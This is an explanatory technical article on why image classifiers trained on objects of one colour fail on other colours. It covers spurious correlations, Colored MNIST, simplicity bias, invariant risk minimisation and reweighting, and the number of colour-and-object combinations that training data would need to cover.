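# Why a classifier trained on one colour of an object fails on other colours, and how much data it takes to fix it

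## What a classifier trained on one colour has and has not learned

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cup", "plate" or "bowl". Engineers collect pictures with known labels, called the training data, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called its weights, until its answers match those labels. A classifier trained only on red cups may fail to recognise a blue one, because nothing in the training pictures showed that colour is irrelevant to whether an object is a cup.

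Classifiers are usually trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong or hesitant answer, and training searches for the weights with the lowest average penalty over the training examples. This is sensible if the pictures the classifier meets later come from the same probability distribution as the training pictures, meaning that each kind of picture appears with the same frequency in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers often create this match themselves by shuffling their data. The original collection behind MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, came from different writers working under different conditions, and the people who prepared MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test portions would resemble each other. Nobody mixes the data outside the laboratory,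 so the data a model meets in use can differ from the data it was trained on. This difference is called a distribution shift.

A picture can be described by its attributes, which are properties of the object or scene that can take several values, such as shape, colour, lighting or background. One attribute is the label. An attribute that should not affect the label is a nuisance attribute, and here that is colour. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats every picture as the result of two steps, first picking a combination of attribute values and then generating a picture with those values. In this account, a distribution shift changes how often each combination is picked but leaves the second step alone. A blue cup at test time therefore looks as a blue cup would have looked in training, had there been one. The engineers want the classifier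 to be invariant to colour, which means its output should stay the same when the colour changes.

### Three training sets and a blue cup

Suppose there are three classes (cups, plates, bowls) and three colours (red, green, blue), which make a grid of nine combinations, or cells. Coverage is the share of those cells that appear in the training data. We can colour 900 training pictures, 300 of each class, in three different ways.

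- **All-red:** every object is red.
- **Colour-coded:** cups are red, plates green and bowls blue.
- **Red-cup:** cups are always red, while plates and bowls come in all three colours, 100 pictures of each.

A classifier trained on any of these may get a blue cup wrong, but the problems differ, and a small calculation separates them. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label into factors, one of which measures what a nuisance attribute contributes. If we ignore shape for simplicity, that factor is the colour's frequency within the class divided by its frequency in the whole training set. A factor of 1 means the colour gives no information about the class. Above 1, the colour counts as evidence for the class, and below 1, as evidence against it.

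In the all-red set, the factor for "red" and "cup" is 1 divided by 1, so colour carries no information about the label. The factor for "blue" and "cup" is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The data contain no evidence about blue cups or any other blue object.

In the colour-coded set, red has a factor of 3 for cups (1 divided by 1/3), which raises the probability of "cup" from one third to certainty. Blue has a factor of 0 (0 divided by 1/3). In the red-cup set, red raises the probability of "cup" less, from one third to 60%, because 300 of the 500 red pictures show cups. Blue again has a factor of 0, because none of the 200 blue pictures shows a cup.

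The blue cup is missing from all three sets. The all-red set gives no basis for classifying it, while the other two support the label "not a cup". In the all-red set, blue is an *unseen value* because it appears nowhere in the training data. In the colour-coded and red-cup sets, the blue cup is an *unseen combination* because blue things and cups both appear, but never together. Only these two sets contain a spurious correlation, a link between a nuisance attribute and the label that holds in training and can fail at test time. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but uses a cue other than the intended one. Colour can be a shortcut only in these two sets, because it never varies in the all-red set.

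Wiles and colleagues distinguish spurious correlation, "low-data drift" (some values of an attribute are rare in training) and "unseen data shift" (some values are absent). They define unseen data shift as requiring at least two values of the attribute in training, because otherwise a model could not learn that the attribute is irrelevant. Training on red and green shapes and testing on blue ones meets that condition, but training only on red shapes does not, so it is a harder problem than the "unseen" condition in their experiments.

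The kinds of shift also differ in how much they reduce accuracy. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses those three definitions and reports results from more than 100,000 models, trained on coloured shapes among other things. Averaged over the methods tested, spurious correlation hurt accuracy most, followed by unseen values and then scarce ones. Adding another shift to a spurious correlation hardly lowered accuracy further. The training data with the spurious correlation still included 1% counterexamples, so a few blue cups among the red ones would not necessarily have helped.

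### A single unit with three colour channels

The difference between "no idea" and "not a cup" shows up in the weights as well, and the simplest possible classifier is enough to show how. A digital colour picture consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. For a pure red object on a black background, the red channel holds the object's silhouette and the other two hold zeros everywhere. A linear unit multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

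s = c + Σᵢ (uᵢrᵢ + vᵢgᵢ + wᵢbᵢ)

Here rᵢ, gᵢ and bᵢ are the red, green and blue brightness of pixel i, the letters u, v and w stand for the weights, and c is a constant. If the score s is above zero the unit's answer is "cup". Training starts from small random weights and then moves each weight, step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss L. The size of the step depends on the gradient, which says how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. For a blue weight the gradient is

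∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂s) · bᵢ

In the all-red set, bᵢ is zero in every picture, so the gradient for the blue weights is zero however wrong the answer was, and those weights never change. The green weights don't change either, for the same reason. Meanwhile, the red weights learn to separate cups from plates and bowls as well as a linear unit can.

When this unit is shown a pure blue cup, all the red terms vanish, leaving s = c + Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ, where the wᵢ are the random numbers from before training. Retraining from another random seed (the number that determines those starting weights) may flip the answer. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) derives the general version of this for linear networks. The weights stay at their starting values along any direction in which the training inputs have no component, however long training lasts. Advani and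 Saxe call these directions a "frozen subspace".

A common exception is training with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, then after 10,000 steps a weight with no gradient has less than 0.01% of its starting value left. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes another training method that removes the leftover weights in the unused directions. Without those leftover weights, the score for a blue cup is just c, and so is the score for a blue plate or a blue bowl. Whether the unit's answer is noise or a constant, it doesn't depend on the object's shape.

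With the other two training sets, the blue weights do change. For the standard loss function in this kind of problem, ∂L/∂s equals p − y, where p is the unit's estimated probability of "cup" and y is 1 for cups and 0 for everything else. Every blue picture in these sets has y = 0, so each one lowers the blue weights beneath its silhouette, and no picture raises them. The unit therefore learns to count blue as evidence against "cup", and the score of a blue cup drops because it covers many of the same pixels as a blue bowl.

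This result carries over only partly to real classifiers. It depends a good deal on the black background. On a white background all three channels are bright, and a red object appears as a dark shape in the green and blue channels. A blue object appears as the same dark shape in the green channel, so part of what the unit learned about shape still applies. A yellow object on black is also less of a problem than a blue one, because yellow is red plus green and the red channel still works. The result also applies less directly to photographs, which rarely contain pure red. In a deep network, which passes the picture through many layers of units, the gradient argument still holds for the first layer. But the later layers have trained on red objects and will respond in some way to whatever the untrained blue weights pass on to them, and we can't tell how from the algebra above.

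Some evidence comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained small networks to steer through a maze towards a coloured line. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed to reach a yellow line on a black background. Yellow lights up both the red and the green channel, so an agent could use either to find the line, and which one it used was arbitrary. When the researchers then offered a red line and a green line, some agents went for red and others for green, in roughly equal numbers, and many had no strong preference.

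Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line on black, which is close to the all-red case. They expected the agents to behave alike because only one channel was available, but when given a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each. One agent, trained only on red goals, capably pursued a blue line over a green alternative. They say they cannot explain the split. The mazes also contained walls and a mouse, whose colours may have given the other channels some training, so this is not a clean test of the frozen weights. The result does fit the broader point that behaviour on a new colour can depend on the seed.

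### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of a colour shortcut is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Using these final labels, they coloured each digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swapped the colours of some digits. As a result, the colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second training set and 10% in the test set.

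A rule that uses only colour is therefore right for 85% of the combined training data (if the two training sets are equally large) and 10% of the test set. A rule that identifies every digit correctly by its shape scores 75% on both, because a random quarter of the labels are wrong. The two kinds of flip are independent, so a small table can cover every combination.

| Out of 100 pictures | Training | Test |
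|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape both give the right label | 63.75 | 7.5 |
| Only colour does | 21.25 | 2.5 |
| Only shape does | 11.25 | 67.5 |
| Neither does | 3.75 | 22.5 |

When the two cues disagree in training, colour is right almost twice as often as shape. The best policy on the training data is to follow colour every time, and a network trained with ERM more or less does this. In the experiment it reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% of random guessing. The same kind of network trained on greyscale versions of the pictures got 73.5% and 73.0%. (The excess of 87.4% over 85% must come from memorising individual pictures, because no rule based on colour and digit alone can beat 85%. And since the test score is above 10%, shape must have had some influence.)

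This benchmark was deliberately designed to make colour a better cue than shape. Without the flipped labels, a shape rule would score 100% in training, and ERM would be expected to learn it. The result therefore shows that ordinary training follows the most predictive cue, not that networks are biased towards colour as such.

All four combinations of the two labels and two colours occur in the Colored MNIST training set, so the failure comes from their proportions. This makes average accuracy a poor guide, and researchers often report worst-group accuracy instead, which is the accuracy on the combination where the classifier does worst. A pure colour rule has 85% average accuracy in training but a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it misclassifies every digit that has the less common colour for its label. Blue, however, never occurs in training. According to *When is invariance useful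 in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), the construction writes each digit into one of two channels and leaves the third at zero. The blue weights are therefore as frozen as in the all-red set.

There are two training sets because the difference between 80% and 90% is the only hint that colour is unreliable, and pooling the pictures removes it. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in both sets, and it reached 66.9% accuracy on the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* later showed that the practical form of the method can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and can do worse than ERM.

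### Many rules fit the same pictures

In Colored MNIST, the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. The all-red and colour-coded sets pose what is perhaps the more basic difficulty, because the right and wrong rules fit them equally well.

A rule that depends only on shape and colour assigns one of three labels to each of the nine cells. The colour-coded training set settles three cells and leaves six open, so 3⁶ = 729 rules fit it, including "go by shape" and "go by colour". The all-red set settles a different three cells and also leaves 729 rules. The red-cup set leaves only green cups and blue cups open, which still allows nine rules. In each case, the remaining rules all have zero training error, so training error cannot distinguish between them.

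Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, state this underdetermination argument formally. They call a colour-coded training set "diagonal" because its filled cells lie along the diagonal of a grid of colours and shapes. Every network that solves the full colour task also solves the diagonal set, and so does every network that solves the full shape task, but no network can solve both full tasks. To find out which rule a network has adopted, one has to include combinations from off the diagonal in the test. Over the whole grid, a network that goes purely by colour scores 100% if the correct labels are colours and, with three classes, 33.3% if they are shapes.

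Engineers normally test a classifier on labelled pictures set aside at random, but this would not reveal any of these problems because pictures set aside from an all-red collection are also red. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give an example that doesn't involve colour in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network scored well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance when position no longer indicated the answer. They note that a network could not have inferred from the training data which rule was intended.

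Changing the random seed alone can move a network from one of these rules to another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained the same models with different seeds in several fields. The retrained models scored equally on ordinary tests but behaved differently under distribution shift.

The network might still classify a blue cup correctly, since the intended rule is one of the 729 it could learn. But something other than fit to the data must determine which rule it learns. Researchers call the sum of such influences the model's inductive bias, which includes the design of the network. In the example with stars and moons, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same weights at every position in the picture.

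Several things might determine whether a classifier recognises an object in a new colour. Trained networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that predicts the label, which is called simplicity bias. Engineers can add pictures of the missing combinations of object and colour, or use augmentation, which means altering the training pictures (by shifting their hue, say) while keeping the labels. The network might also form a factorised representation, an internal encoding in which each attribute contributes a separate part, so that it can combine "blue" learned from a plate with "cup" learned from a red cup.

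One result suggests that these influences affect colour and shape differently. Wiles and colleagues left one value of the nuisance attribute out of training and then tested models on it. Methods varied in how well they named the shape of an object in a new colour, but every method was almost perfect at naming the colour of a new shape.

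## The view that networks choose colour because it is the easiest cue

The colour-coded training set is consistent with 729 rules, and nothing in the pictures favours colour over shape. If networks still learn the colour rule almost every time, the preference must come from the learner. This is the argument from simplicity bias, and the best evidence for it comes from experiments in which every cue predicts the label equally well.

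### Training sets in which every cue works

Scimeca and colleagues built their diagonal training sets by adding colour to dSprites, a collection of small pictures of triangles, squares and ellipses on a black background. Each of the three classes had its own colour, shape, scale and orientation, so any one of these attributes was enough to classify every training picture correctly. They trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points: a plain feedforward network, a ResNet (a convolutional network with connections that skip layers) and a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other. They tested the networks on all combinations of the four attributes and scored the answers against each attribute in turn.

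All three kinds of network were right almost 100% of the time when scored against colour. The feedforward network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other attributes, the score expected from a rule that uses only colour. The ResNet also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on scale instead. In photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age, though no cue dominated as much as colour had.

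Their explanation starts from the number of ways a network can encode a rule. Many different settings of the weights produce the same rule, and if far more of them produce "go by colour" than "go by shape", training from a random start is more likely to end at colour. Earlier theoretical work supplies a bound on this:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that randomly chosen weights produce the rule f, K(f) is the length of the shortest description of that rule, and a and b are constants, with a above zero. Nobody can compute K exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues instead looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels with under 1% error. The network needed about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough.

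They also took a network that had learned the shape rule from a full grid of pictures labelled by shape, shifted its weights at random and retrained it on the diagonal set. As the shifts got larger, the network drifted to the colour rule. A network that started with the colour rule returned to it even after large shifts. This would be expected if colour solutions fill most of the space. However, stability didn't always match simplicity. Shape solutions were more stable than scale solutions, although scale needs fewer weights and the ResNet relied on it more.

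All the colours in these tests also appeared in training, so the evidence is about unseen combinations of object and colour. A preference for easy cues does not explain why a network trained on the all-red set fails on blue objects, because colour could not help it tell the classes apart in that set.

### Why colour still counts when shape is enough

In a diagonal set, colour predicts the label perfectly. Most training sets contain a few exceptions, such as blue cups among the red ones, which make shape the better cue. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) asked why classifiers still learn to rely on a spurious feature such as colour. To rule out the obvious explanations, they studied tasks in which the true feature fully determines the label and even a linear classifier can use it.

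Suppose shape is a single number, +1 for cups and −1 for plates, and colour is another, +1 for red and −1 for blue. Most cups are red and most plates are blue. The data sit at the four corners of a square. A max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, separates cups from plates by shape alone, however rare the blue cups are. So the imbalance alone does not explain the failure. Nagarajan and colleagues found two further causes, which they call geometric and statistical skews.

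The geometric skew arises because real shapes vary and some cups are hard to tell from plates. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training picture a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Nagarajan and colleagues found that these weights grow with the number of pictures, and they suspect this is because larger sets contain more hard cases.

An example with invented numbers shows why this brings colour in. Fitting 1,000 pictures by shape alone requires weights of size 10, but fitting just the 100 counterexamples (blue cups and red plates) requires only size 2. A colour weight of 1 gives the 900 ordinary pictures their required score of 1. It also lowers each counterexample's score by 1, so shape must now contribute 2 instead of 1, which doubles the shape weights to size 4. The total size is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, instead of 10, provided the new shape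 weights don't push any ordinary picture to the wrong side. The smallest weights therefore include colour, although shape alone could classify every picture.

The statistical skew comes from how training proceeds. At the start, every picture has about the same loss, so the first step moves the colour weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of pictures whose colour agrees with the label. For p = 0.9, that is 0.8. Later steps undo this only slowly, because by then the network classifies most pictures correctly and the gradients are tiny. In the linear case, colour's contribution relative to shape's shrinks as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring t, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

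Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this second effect by copying pictures. They started with a balanced set in which each image appeared once with the usual spurious feature and once with the opposite one, then duplicated the usual versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new shapes and left the geometry unchanged, yet networks trained on the larger set relied more on the spurious feature. This happened with handwritten digits and with small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset that had a coloured line added to them.

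Another of their experiments shows that colour can reduce accuracy even when it has no visible link to the label. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test pictures green, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by 20%. They traced the drop to an invisible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

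### What a network learns first

In the theoretical paper *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance among pictures in a version of Colored MNIST, and digit class for 16.61%. The network learned colour quickly at the start of training and the digit only later.

The real gap is probably much wider than these figures suggest. In the paper's data, 90% of each class had its usual colour, so the average pictures of the two classes differ in colour by 80% as much as the average red and green pictures do. Variance is proportional to the square of this difference, so colour alone would give the digit class 64% of 25.43%, or 16.3%. That leaves only about 0.3 percentage points of the 16.61% for the shape of the digit.

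Why variance should matter is clearest from the neural tangent kernel, a table with one entry for each pair of training pictures. The entry measures how much a training step on one picture changes the network's output for the other. Two red objects are bright in the same channel, so a step on one tends to move the output for the other as well. One can split the table into patterns, called eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. In very wide networks trained with squared error, the error along pattern i shrinks in proportion to

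e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the step size and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. If the colour pattern has twice the eigenvalue of the shape pattern, the colour error is down to 1% of its starting value by the time the shape error reaches 10%.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked this out for linear networks and data that fall into clusters, such as red cups and blue cups. Patterns that belong to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and all clusters have the same spread, a cluster's weight in the final output is

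w = πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the spread within it. Take two equally common classes in which 95% of objects have the usual colour. A cluster of ordinary objects then has π = 0.475 and a cluster of counterexamples has π = 0.025. With m = 1 and a spread of 0.5, their weights are 0.49 and 0.05. With a spread of 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.71, and with no spread at all they are equal.

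How strongly colour dominates after training therefore depends on how much the pictures vary within each group. Lim and colleagues showed that colour can still dominate even when the training method penalises large margins, so the geometric skew cannot fully explain it. They found a similar pattern in a ResNet trained on image sets such as one of cats and dogs in which most of the cats were dark. The shortcut predicted the label less well than the intended feature did, but it was closer to the patterns that networks learn first.

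In the experiments with equal cues, Scimeca and colleagues call a cue easy if a small network can compute it, whereas Lim and colleagues call a cue easy if it has a large eigenvalue. These definitions can lead to different predictions. For example, making the colours fainter would not make the rule for classifying by colour any more complex, and only the second definition clearly predicts that the network would learn it more slowly.

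Neither account proves much about how a nonlinear network behaves from the start of training to the end. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives such a proof for one artificial problem. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the "exclusive or", XOR), so neither number predicts it alone. The third number agrees with the label except in a small share λ of cases, and the remaining numbers are random. The third number represents colour, and the XOR represents shape.

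They proved what happens in a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a fresh random batch of examples:

1. In a very short first phase, the sign of each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of the unit's output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially and overtake all the others.
3. The network soon classifies the ordinary examples with high confidence, so their gradients fade, and the XOR part stays suppressed.

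With as much data as it would take to learn XOR alone, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on counterexamples as d grows. But the proof also requires λ to shrink towards zero, whereas 15% of Colored MNIST's training examples are counterexamples. For a fixed share of counterexamples, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR too, in separate units, while keeping the shortcut. Li and colleagues saw a similar division in a network with 32 units in its last hidden layer, where three units carried the digit and one carried the colour.

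The two papers seem to disagree about small batches. Li and colleagues conclude that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut and that small batches favour the true feature, but in the XOR proof the network favours the shortcut even when trained in batches. The near-perfect correlation in the proof may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' conclusion also rests on strong assumptions, including that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist. In the experiment, small batches raised test accuracy from 97.10% to 98.06%, but the test pictures had the same colour correlation as the training pictures, so these results are little evidence of how well the network would recognise a blue cup.

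### Agents that look for a colour channel

Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It reliably chose the gem. The agent had apparently learned to seek the colour rather than the shape, as simplicity bias would predict.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined this result and noticed that shrinking the pictures before they reached the network made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. So they built a simpler maze with pure colours and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. Most of the first 100 agents again strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents went for the line. If the agents were simply looking for yellow, a green line should have attracted them no more than a red one.

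Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to a yellow line being visible in both the red and green channels. An agent that relies on the red channel barely detects a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both objects, and the researchers hypothesise that these are the agents that chose the green line. In the experiment on black backgrounds, where the preferred channel varied with the random seed, an agent's preference between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between a red line and a yellow gem. The researchers had expected a closer relationship.

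This is consistent with part of the simplicity explanation, since the agents relied on brightness in one channel, which is about as simple as a cue can be. But the red and green channels are equally simple, so simplicity cannot determine which one an agent uses. It also does not explain why an agent that detects both a green line and a yellow gem would choose the line, unless the agent had also learned something about shape.

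Another experiment suggests that the preference for colour over shape is even less general. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and then offered them a white gem and a yellow line. Only one capable agent strongly preferred the gem, which matched the training object in colour but not in shape.

The maze also differs from the diagonal sets in that its goal kept one colour throughout training, as in the all-red set, and the new goals had colours that no training goal had. Scimeca and colleagues gave each class its own colour and got the same preference from every seed. Simplicity bias therefore seems to predict well how networks handle unseen combinations, but for unseen colours the picture's encoding and the random seed seem to matter more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that their mazes were too uniform for agents to learn much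 about shape, and they expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape.

### Two ways to make colour less attractive

If training drifts towards colour, one remedy is to change what training rewards. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST, needs data from several environments, such as that benchmark's two training sets. It splits the network into a part Φ that extracts features and a classifier w on top, and looks for

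min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Colour fails the condition because the best classifier based on colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, and no single w can produce both. The digit's shape meets the condition because 75% is the right confidence in both environments.

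This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rₑ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Φ is now the whole network, w is a fixed multiplier, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if slightly scaling the output up or down would not improve the fit in that environment.

On Colored MNIST, we calculate that a pure colour rule has a lower total of loss and weighted penalty than a pure shape rule until the penalty weight λ reaches about 19. The colour rule, with 85% confidence, has a loss of 0.85 over the two environments and a penalty of 0.015. The shape rule, with 75% confidence, has a loss of 1.12 and no penalty. In the published experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy at test and 70.8% in training, not far below the network that saw only greyscale pictures.

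Group reweighting is simpler. It sorts the training pictures into groups and gives the neglected groups more weight. One version gives every group the same total weight, and another, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the worst group:

min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

Whether reweighting helps depends on how researchers define the groups. If each combination of label and colour is a group, equal weighting makes each Colored MNIST counterexample count 5.7 times as much as an ordinary picture. The colour rule is then right 50% of the time, while the shape rule is still right 75% of the time. If the groups are the two environments, reweighting doesn't help, because colour is right at least 80% of the time in any mixture of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the solution for the worst environment is also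 a stationary point of some weighted average over environments.

Reweighting by cell requires a colour label for every training picture and at least one picture in each cell. It also corrects only one of the two skews. Giving a picture extra weight is like adding copies of it, which doesn't change the geometry of the data, so a network that fits every picture may still rely on colour.

LaBonte and Muthukumar discuss two methods that try to replace colour labels with assumptions about what the network has learned. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn spurious features faster than true ones, and their proof supports this for the XOR problem. Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has learned both features but weights them badly. The second assumption looks plausible when the network sees a steady supply of counterexamples, but much less so when the correlation is nearly perfect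 and the network never learns the true feature.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

These remedies have a disappointing record outside the problems that inspired them. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced the DomainBed test suite and trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight other methods on seven data sets. They gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings, such as penalty strength. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

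Their Colored MNIST results show how much depends on the way researchers choose those settings. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Pictures used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Pictures from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

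(The figures are averages over three runs, with a different environment as the test each time. In two of them the environment with reversed colours is part of the training data and makes colour unreliable, which would explain why ERM does so much better here than the 17.1% it reached in the original experiment.)

IRM has a clear advantage only in the last row, where the researchers chose the settings using pictures from the test environment. Anyone who had such pictures in practice would already know that colour was misleading. The first row is closer to normal practice, but its selection method favours models that rely on colour, because colour also predicts the labels of the held-out pictures. DomainBed used environments as the groups for group DRO, so these results aren't evidence against reweighting by label and colour.

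Later results on photographs and drawings were no better. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports averages over five of the DomainBed data sets: 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests this may be because adding a penalty makes the network fit its training data less well, which hurts it everywhere. It proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions that already have the lowest possible training loss. That makes sense when shape is enough to classify every picture, but on Colored MNIST it would seem to rule out the right answer, since the shape rule has a higher training loss than the colour rule.

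Even on coloured digits, IRM's success depends on how the colours vary. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes an experiment with two colours per label in which IRM did no better than ERM under either of two ways of forming environments, while a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. This would be expected if the labels shared no colours, because colour would then predict the label perfectly in every environment and would count as invariant. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports runs in which colour, rather than the digit, was the stable cue, and the failures of the penalty version of IRM were easier to see in those runs.

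A more basic objection is that IRM can fail when there are too few training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assumed unlimited data from each environment and analysed a model in which some features keep the same relation to the label everywhere, while others, the environmental features, change between environments. If the picture is a linear function of the features, IRM finds the right classifier when there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features. With that many or fewer, its solution relies on the environmental features.

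Suppose, for example, that colour is a strong cue and background a weak one in the first environment, and the reverse is true in the second. Each cue on its own is unstable, but their sum can be equally predictive in both environments, so it passes the test for invariance. A third environment, in which both cues are weak, would show that the sum is unstable too. Colored MNIST has two environments and essentially one spurious dimension, which makes it about the easiest case possible.

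The result is worse for nonlinear functions. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that there is always a classifier that almost satisfies the IRM objective and behaves like the right one on the training environments, but behaves like the ERM solution in environments that are different enough. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. They extended these results to several successors of IRM.

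The objective permits such a classifier, but training may not find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that their theory required far more environments than their experiments seemed to need. Still, in the linear case the number required grows only with the number of spurious dimensions. Ten dimensions require eleven environments, whereas ten attributes with just two values each produce 1,024 combinations.

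## The view that the data must cover every combination

If the data causes the failure, changing the data may fix it. When a training set shows every object equally often in every colour, colour gives no information about the label. Among rules that use only shape and colour, just one then fits every picture. A network's preference for easy cues does little harm here, because the easy cue no longer works. For cups, plates and bowls in three colours, this takes pictures of all nine combinations of object and colour. But colour is only one of many attributes that can become a shortcut, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as other attributes are included.

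### Counting the cells

If there are m attributes and attribute i has vᵢ values, the number of cells is

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ

which becomes vᵐ if every attribute has v values. A new attribute therefore multiplies the number of cells instead of adding to it.

Suppose a company wants a classifier to recognise 10 classes of kitchenware in 12 colours and 5 materials, under 8 kinds of lighting, on 10 backgrounds and from 6 viewpoints. That makes 10 × 12 × 5 × 8 × 10 × 6 = 288,000 combinations, or 28.8 million pictures at 100 per combination. A photographer who took one picture every ten seconds, day and night, would need about nine years. One more attribute with ten values, such as the pattern printed on the object, would multiply the work by ten, to 288 million pictures and about 91 years.

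The figure of 100 pictures per cell is arbitrary, but the calculation also makes a more important assumption, that the classifier learns nothing about one cell from pictures in another. This would be true of a lookup table with a separate entry for each cell. A neural network uses the same weights for all its pictures, so some of what it learns from red cups may carry over to blue ones. The total number of cells is therefore an upper limit on how many the training data must cover, and people who disagree about how to fix the failure mostly disagree about how far below that limit a real network can go.

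Even a full grid, which includes every combination of the 12 colours and 10 classes, covers only those colours and classes. If purple is not among the 12, a purple cup still has a colour absent from the training data.

### Yuille and Liu's 10³⁹ pictures of one object

In *Deep Nets*, an opinion paper about computer vision, Yuille and Liu (2018) consider how many different pictures a graphics program could make of a single object. The program has 13 parameters for things such as camera position, lighting and the object's texture. If each parameter has 1,000 possible values, the program can produce 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ pictures. They estimate that a person sees about 10⁹ images a year, at 30 per second, so seeing them all would take 10³⁰ years.

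This is still a simple kind of scene, with one object and a few backgrounds. Yuille and Liu point out that other things can hide parts of an object in exponentially many ways. If we divide a cup into 20 patches, each either visible or hidden, there are about a million possible patterns (2²⁰). Adding more objects to the scene multiplies the number again.

They conclude that data sets may never be large enough to train networks for such variety. They argue that data sets may never be large enough to test the networks either, because engineers learn little from testing on a random sample unless it represents the pictures the system will meet. They think this is a gap in machine learning theory, which has not directly addressed how large a data set must be to represent the world.

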